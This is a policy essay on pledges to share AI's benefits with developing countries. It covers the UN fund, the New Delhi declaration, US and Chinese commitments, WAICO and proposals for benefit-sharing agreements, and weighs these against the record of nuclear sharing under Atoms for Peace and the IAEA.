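At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That is about $1.50 for each of the two billion people without internet access. Guterres was appealing for others to contribute, and he named no donors or deadline. In July he opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and listed capacity as one of his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

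Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN farming fund endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The United States, China and Russia were among them, probably because the declaration requires so little of its endorsers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mentions no sum of money. On access to AI resources, the endorsers only "take note" of a charter they call "voluntary and non-binding". The most concrete item, which counts as an offer, is the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

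Two months earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had proposed a much stronger text, in which signatories would commit to open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run), culturally representative datasets and responsible licences. The final declaration says only that open-source applications can help spread AI "where appropriate".

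India's technology minister said the country had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments at the summit, NewsX reported. That is more than 80 times the target for the UN's fund. But investors expect a return, and few other developing countries have a market comparable to India's.

American policy has moved from aid towards exports. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed $100 million to AI projects in Africa. The following year the State Department launched a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of AI abroad, from chips to applications. Earlier, between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank had authorised nearly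 $8 million for low- and middle-income countries to buy American AI, about an eightieth of what it had lent for the Bataan reactor.

China has made the most specific pledges. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six groups of countries, and the use of an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these pledges. They have a named supplier and numbers that anyone can check, though no court could enforce them. They are also modest. Spread over 130 countries, 1,000 places a year is fewer than eight each, and some may be in short seminars.

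The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and outside the UN system. China's premier had proposed it a year earlier. The organisation is to prioritise AI training and technical cooperation, match suppliers with users, and support the UN's work on AI, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. By August it had 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any EU country.

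Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A treaty can bind its members to cooperate without obliging any of them to supply a particular chip or model, and the priorities SESEC describes are general aims.

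The table classes the main pledges as forecasts, offers or commitments, as far as they fit:

| Date | Pledge | Amount | Class | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | None | Commitment in wording only | None that a country could enforce |
| 2023 | US, Britain, Canada and partners: AI projects in Africa | $100 million | Commitment | Political |
| 2024 | US partnership on AI for developing countries | $100 million | Commitment | Political |
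| 2025 | US programme of AI exports | Depends on sales | Offer | Only through later contracts |
| February 2026 | UN global fund | $3 billion target | Appeal | None |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | None | Offer of shared tools | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | Xi's training places and weather system | 5,000 places; 30 countries | Commitment | Political |
| July 2026 | WAICO | No fixed deliveries among its priorities | Commitment to cooperate | Treaty, awaiting approvals |

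None of these is purely a forecast, but the companies' missions depend on a forecast. DeepMind can "ensure AI benefits everyone" only if AI proves as valuable as the company expects.

### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues group the kinds of sharing by what is shared. One group is the resources for building AI: computing power (compute), skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute and let researchers apply for time on it, as European states do with the particle accelerators at CERN, or they could pay for developers in poor countries to rent it over the internet. Rented compute requires no construction and can grow with demand, but the provider can withdraw it.

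These resources are worth little separately. A ministry with a thousand chips and no engineers can't use them, and engineers without compute tend to emigrate. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Xi's training places would help only with skills.

Sharing access means letting people use systems that others have built. They can use a finished application such as a chatbot, connect their own software to a model on the developer's computers, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Governments could subsidise the price, and companies could charge less in poor countries. As of January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That is 21% of the average annual income in a country at the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group ($1,145). Lower local prices are common for films and software,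 but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and some AI companies were already selling at a loss.

Money is the most flexible thing to share, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on something more useful, such as a clinic. Companies could pay directly, as under the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Shares would pay most if AI companies became very profitable, which is when workers elsewhere might most need help.

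The choice between cash and a national computing centre depends on the aim. Cash does little to help a country build its own AI industry, but a computing centre may do little for the country's poorest citizens.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties with sharing the benefits of AI. Sharing may be redundant, because markets will spread AI anyway. It may also be politically intractable, increase the risks from AI, conflict with the strategic aims of the leading states, or give those states a means of coercion.

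The record of foreign aid supports the second worry. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded it, and no international court makes the others pay. An AI fund would seek money from the same governments, or from companies whose shareholders also want that money.

Sharing a capable AI model carries risks because it can help a chemist design a weapon as well as a medicine. A developer that releases a model's parameters cannot recall them if someone finds a dangerous use. Helping more developers build frontier models could also increase competition and tempt them all to cut safety testing. Dennis and colleagues think these harms could even outweigh the benefits of sharing. The risks justify care with the most capable models, but they are little reason to withhold a crop-disease app, training places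 or cash.

Strategic rivalry limits what the leading states will share. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. A poor country may therefore find it easier to get an older model than the latest chips.

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can block a terrorist from using it, but the same control allows coercion, because the developer can also cut off a ministry whose government has displeased Washington or Beijing. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can take it back from its users, whether they are terrorists or a hospital in Lusaka. Dennis and colleagues recommend controlled access for risky systems and call for ways to hold suppliers to their promises, but they don't show how a small country could have both.

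Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They argue that sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China and force poor countries to choose between the two as suppliers. They suggest that poor countries bargain. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could ask for better terms in return for access to its customers. That seems right for India, but Lesotho has no such leverage unless it negotiates as part of a group.

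### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues), published by the Oxford initiative in December 2025, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues had treated the spread of dangerous capabilities mainly as an objection to sharing, although they also discussed bargains in which countries accept safety rules in return for benefits, including a proposal modelled on Atoms for Peace.

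The framework also sets out what countries need before they can use shared AI. This addition is useful because a supplier could otherwise count a delivery as a success even if nobody can use it. But both additions give suppliers grounds to refuse. A supplier could refuse for commercial reasons while claiming that a model was too dangerous to share or that a country was not ready to receive it.

The initiative's proposals for the New Delhi summit were more practical. They included a patent pool for important AI techniques, like those global health bodies have arranged for some medicines, and a review led by developing countries of AI's benefits and harms in those countries. The review would be cheap and is probably the most urgent of these ideas, since there is little evidence about AI's harms in poor countries.

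### What has arrived so far

Most of the AI that people in developing countries can use today came from companies looking for users. By January 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude had free versions and were available in most of the world. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Download counts show that anyone with a good enough computer can get these models, but not how many people use them or what they gain from them.

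Heavy use was still expensive. At the start of 2025, it cost about $18 to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's better models, read a million tokens (fragments of words) and write another million. A million tokens is roughly eight or nine books' worth of text. The $18 was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability were falling quickly, so these percentages overstate the cost of the same work now.

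Markets also left some countries without access to certain AI models for reasons unrelated to poverty. In January 2025 Claude was unavailable in nine UN member states, including Iran, Libya, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela. Six of the nine, including China, are now members of WAICO. Lack of access gives some of these governments a practical reason to join a Chinese-led organisation, which Fortune (2026) reported was seen as a response to the United States.

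Compute has spread much less than models have. The United States and China control far more of it than any other country, and the public computing schemes that Dennis and colleagues list are in the United States, Britain and the EU. Some companies are building in poorer countries. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya that included an innovation laboratory in Nairobi. The programme is a commercial investment meant to win customers, even if the announcement sounded like aid.

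Deliberate efforts to share AI's benefits are small by comparison. The two American-backed funding pledges nominally total $200 million. WAICO had yet to begin full operations in November 2026, and Xi's promises run until 2031. So pledges can explain very little of the AI use in developing countries so far. Companies may have been providing free chatbots at a loss to gain users. If so, investors have paid for a large transfer to poor countries without intending to, and could end it by asking for profits.

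### Does AI spread without help?

One argument against deliberate sharing is that software costs almost nothing to copy. A power plant has to be built in each country that wants one, but a model trained in California can be used in Kampala the same day. Hardly anyone needs to train a model to benefit from one. Competition has cut prices, and at the start of 2025 the best free models were nearly as good as the best paid ones. If paying for sharing slowed the leading developers, it might even hurt poor countries by delaying discoveries that would have reached them anyway.

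This is a strong argument about software, and governments that want to subsidise chatbots should have to answer it. It is much weaker for people who cannot get online. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) puts their number at two billion. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people used the internet in 2023, and one study cited by Dennis and colleagues found access rates of 47% in the region's towns and 12% in the countryside. Many places also lack reliable electricity, so a free model is no use there. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reported in July that such structural barriers were still holding back access.

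But electricity, internet cables and the schooling people need to judge a chatbot's answers are ordinary development projects, useful with or without AI. Dennis and colleagues count funding digital infrastructure among the promising, low-risk steps that donors could take immediately. A government could accept that advice and still think a special AI fund unnecessary.

The language problem is more specific to AI. Developers have built most leading models primarily for English speakers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that poorer countries often have to rely on systems trained on Western data, which may fit local conditions badly. Companies have little commercial reason to collect text in languages whose speakers have little money. The remedy is fairly cheap, however. The Canadian company Cohere's Aya project gathered data in dozens of neglected languages,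 and Nigeria has produced an open-source model for several of its own languages. Such projects are a good use for a modest public fund.

The hardest point to answer is that subscription income and gains in share prices go mostly to investors in a few countries, even if free access helps a shopkeeper in Dhaka write better letters. AI may also take over the cheap, labour-intensive work that many poor countries sell abroad. A country could then become poorer despite having excellent free chatbots. Economists disagree widely about how likely this is, and cheaper goods and services would offset some of the loss.

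Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that the opportunity to use it does not satisfy that claim. By that standard, the number of countries where a model is available is weak evidence that its benefits are shared. If AI shifts income from workers to owners on a large scale, cheaper subscriptions will not make up for lost wages, and developing countries would need a share of that income. This kind of sharing has the least support so far, since OpenAI has dropped its profit cap and the UN's fund began with a target but no donors.

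## What the nuclear record suggests about sharing advanced AI

Most pledges to share AI require little of the countries that would benefit. A few writers have instead proposed a trade in which a small group develops the most advanced systems and shares the gains, while other countries accept limits on building their own. The NPT was a similar bargain over nuclear technology, so the nuclear record gives some idea of where such a trade could go wrong.

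### Restraint in exchange for benefits

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group that most states could join. The proposal borrows openly from Eisenhower. Members would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), share the benefits of safe systems, and keep chips and data centres from countries that stayed outside. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. The threat of being denied chips has some force because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A favourable comment in Harvard JOLT, a law journal, describes the method as "leveraging technological dependencies".

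O'Keefe concedes that some people in the Global South understandably think the IAEA's sharing has fallen short of its aims. O'Keefe therefore argues that recipients should be "in the driver's seat", choosing among cheap access to models, versions adapted to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash, but admits that nobody is close to knowing what a fair scheme would look like.

The proposal in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear institutions more closely. An international AI agency would inspect AI development and spread its benefits, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips.

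Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the most detailed terms, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside the joint project. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would together hold 15%, and later investors could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population.

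To be in good standing, a non-member must not attack members or, without permission, train a model using more than 10^27 operations. It could then buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect its share of the profits. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

If every country outside the founding nine qualified, Ghana, with about 35 million people, would hold roughly 0.05% of the equity. In a year when the project paid out $100 billion, Ghana would get about $51 million. That is about 50 times what the IAEA's aid programme spends on an average recipient, but only about $1.45 per Ghanaian. For each Ghanaian to get $145, the project would have to pay out $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output.

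Ghana would have almost no say in the matter, because votes are allocated by equity. Removing a country's good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, and the founders would hold 67%. The author concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from controlling AGI alone.

Most poor countries would give up nothing for now by accepting the limit on training. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion. Countries without a nuclear industry similarly gave up little by joining the NPT, so they had little to withhold when the benefits disappointed them. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen expects that a state with an advanced AI programme would want a share of power, not just of the benefits, before giving up the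 programme. Justen also warns that payments for slowing down could tempt states to speed up first. Forethought's formula pays non-members according to population, so it does not tempt them to do this.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many writers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that bombs need special materials that leave traces inspectors can find, while AI is mostly software. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has far more uses and that no AI input is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. It also argues that the strategic value of AI rises gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that any fixed level of AI ability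 soon becomes cheap and widespread, however expensive it was at first.

Belfield responds that training a frontier model requires enormous amounts of equipment and energy, even if the finished model is easy to copy. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield acknowledges that this argument assumes the best models will keep needing far more computing power than others.

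These objections are mainly about whether anyone can control AI. They are less relevant to whether rich countries will keep promises to poor ones, which depends on who pays, who decides and who can back out. But they do affect the proposed trade, because if chips are hard to withhold, the United States has less to offer in return for restraint and recipients have less to fear from being cut off.

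Supporters of the comparison often cite the IAEA's success. Belfield says most assessments find the agency "remarkably successful" at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Afina and Lewis, who reject the model for AI, still call the agency's safeguards work "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that 32 nations run nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons.

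The evidence on inspection is fairly good, but the claim about promoting nuclear energy is much weaker for poor countries. Most of those 32 nations are not developing countries, and the IAEA's aid programme played no direct part in building power stations in those that are. An AI agency could inspect as well as the IAEA does and still deliver little to developing countries. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) adds that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself and relies on major powers, which may change their minds, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. An agency with similar powers could report that a supplier had broken a promise to share, but could not force the supplier to keep it.

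*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what has failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The works deal mainly with the early control of new technologies, international security, institutions and domestic safety. Some discuss benefit-sharing, but what recipients received is not a main subject.

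Hatz also reports the objection that nuclear history is a single case. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe similar disappointments in other fields. Developing countries supply genetic material for health research but usually do not receive the resulting products, and few have gained much from space technology despite the UN's call for it to benefit everyone. Some causes of the nuclear shortfall were therefore probably not specific to reactors.

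### Promises made before anyone knew the cost

Eisenhower promoted nuclear power before his officials had compared its cost with the alternatives, and reactors later became more expensive. AI companies are also making promises under great uncertainty, but the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving roughly every three months. A company that had promised poor countries this level of ability in 2022 could have delivered it very cheaply two years later.

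A supplier could keep a vague promise of "access to AI" by providing a model that everyone else has stopped using. Profits are also much harder to predict than prices. If competition drives prices down to cost, a 10% share of the profits will pay almost nothing, even though users will gain a great deal.

### Products too large for the buyer

Small grids are mostly not a problem for AI, since a customer can buy a single answer from a computer abroad. The exception is training frontier models. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run in 2030 could need 5,000 MW, ten times Niger's generating capacity.

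Running models for a whole population takes much less power, at least for simple uses. Suppose 10 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and peak demand is three times the average. The country would then need about 3,500 chips, drawing around 5 MW including cooling. If each person instead had AI agents that used a million tokens a day, the chips would draw about 500 MW, as much as all of Niger's power plants can produce.

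A poor country's government can start with a hundred chips and add more later, which gives chips one great advantage over reactors.

### Help for those already equipped

IAEA aid went mainly to countries that already had nuclear laboratories, because a country needs skills and equipment to make full use of help. The same is true of help with AI. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centres with the chips that AI needs. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips.

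In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues consider a public-private body that would distribute AI to underserved countries, drawing on the examples of the vaccine alliance Gavi and the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. They doubt it would promote development effectively, because the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone". A technologist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly wanted open access to come with the local capacity to use it.

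AI needs less preparation than a reactor. A farmer with a phone can use a chatbot that works in the local language, even if the country has no AI laboratory. How support is allocated also matters. A fund that asked ministries for technical proposals, as the IAEA does, would probably favour countries that already had AI specialists, while cash paid according to population would not.

### Access that the supplier can withdraw

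Tarapur and KANUPP suffered when their suppliers changed the terms. Several AI proposals would make this kind of dependence the main means of enforcement. *Chips for Peace* would expel countries that broke the rules and cut them off from frontier hardware and software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that the United States and its partners could control who runs AI models, at what scale and for which queries. CNAS (2024) describes exported chips with a built-in operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence, so a buyer who had paid for a chip would still need the supplier's consent to use it.

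A supplier can withdraw AI faster than nuclear fuel. Tarapur could keep running on its fuel stock after a supplier left, but a company can block access to its model within minutes, and a hospital cannot stockpile answers to future questions. However, a customer can also switch to a rival's model much faster than it can change a reactor's fuel, as long as a rival is willing to sell. *Chips for Peace* would weaken that protection by getting the main suppliers to act together.

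Cut-offs may also fail, as they did with India and Pakistan. Gomes expects restrictions on AI to push users towards smuggled chips, open-weight models and suppliers outside Western rules. By December 2025, American authorities had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about eight months.

An open-weight model is more secure against a supply cut-off than anything a reactor supplier could offer, but running a large model still requires chips and power.

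### Voluntary money

The IAEA's aid depends on voluntary contributions because the main donors wanted to control the amount, and they would have the same reason to keep control of an AI fund. O'Keefe acknowledges that funding has been a persistent problem for arms control bodies and that governments may be no more generous in future.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. These institutions could manage the money well, but someone would still have to provide it. Belfield mentions two French ideas from 2024, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries.

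An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could easily end up with the same divided budget, in which contributions are compulsory for inspections but voluntary for aid. The equity Forethought proposes would be more dependable, because payments would come from profits and wouldn't need a new appeal each year. They would still stop if the project made no profit or the founders decided that a country was no longer in good standing.

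### What a better agreement would contain

Atoms for Peace also shows the cost of sharing too freely. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how nuclear trade, especially under the programme, accelerated the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel. Any protection for recipients therefore has to allow for what a hostile or careless government could do with the thing it receives. The options differ a great deal:

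| What is shared | Can the supplier take it back? | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | No | Low, though a government can spend it on anything |
| Training | No | Usually low, but depends on the subject |
| Access to a model on the supplier's computers | Yes, at once | Misuse that monitoring fails to catch |
| Chips | Only with built-in controls | Resale, or training a dangerous model |
| Model parameters | No | Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards |

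A useful pledge would name a supplier, a quantity and a deadline. For access to AI, it could require a model no more than a year behind the best one on sale, so that the supplier could not substitute an obsolete one. It should also include a measure of use, because a computing centre could stand idle, as many research reactors have.

A fixed delivery is risky if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace*, which introduces a series that Hatz co-wrote, expresses doubt that the old bargain can work for AI, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. It suggests "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests find a dangerous capability that the parties have defined in advance. The same rule could govern sharing. If a test found such a capability, the supplier could withhold the model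 but would owe a safer one or cash of equal value, so it would not save money by refusing.

**Assured funding** poses the least security risk, because money adds no dangerous capability directly. Compulsory dues would be the simplest method, but the main IAEA donors rejected them and would probably do so again. Giving an independent trust shares in AI companies or a joint project may be more realistic, since it takes one political decision instead of one every year. If a country lost its good standing, the trust could hold its dividends until the dispute ended, so the other shareholders would gain nothing by excluding it.

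**Recipients' role in the design.** O'Keefe wants developing countries involved in the decisions, as do Dennis and colleagues. India and Brazil joined the drafting of the IAEA's Statute late and won little that obliged anyone to pay. Recipients of AI would need votes on the budget and on what counts as delivery. They could cast those votes without seeing a model's parameters. Ho and colleagues warn that broad membership can slow decisions on urgent risks. A smaller group could reasonably handle emergencies, as long as it could not use them to change the terms of sharing.

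The interests of suppliers and recipients conflict most directly over whether recipients should be protected from being cut off. O'Keefe worries that a country could break the agreement and keep the computing power or model parameters it had received. Recipients fear running their hospitals and tax offices on a system that a foreign government can switch off.

Toner's argument suggests a partial answer. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, giving a ministry another model with that ability adds little danger. Suppliers could therefore hand over older models permanently and keep the newest on their own computers. They would have to judge each model by what it can do without its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

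For the newest models, a contract could bar the supplier from adding conditions to services already agreed. Such added conditions were Pakistan's main grievance over KANUPP. The contract could also allow immediate suspension for a specified danger, provided that people the supplier did not appoint then review it. Justen suggests that a neutral party could hold valuable resources that a state would lose if it broke the agreement. If a health ministry paid $10 million a year for a system and needed 18 months to replace it, a deposit of $15 million would match its payments over that period. A similar principle could apply to chips with operating licences. Gomes proposes that regional bodies such as the African Union verify compliance, so that rich countries would not be the only judges.

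These protections depend on the supplier having something to lose. Justen warns that a country with extremely advanced AI might be able to break almost any agreement with few consequences. Guest (2026) and co-authors sketch ways the United States could credibly make a more basic promise, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If Justen's fear is realistic, developing countries should press for benefits that are safe to share and impossible to withdraw, such as money, training and copies of older models, while the leading countries still want their cooperation.
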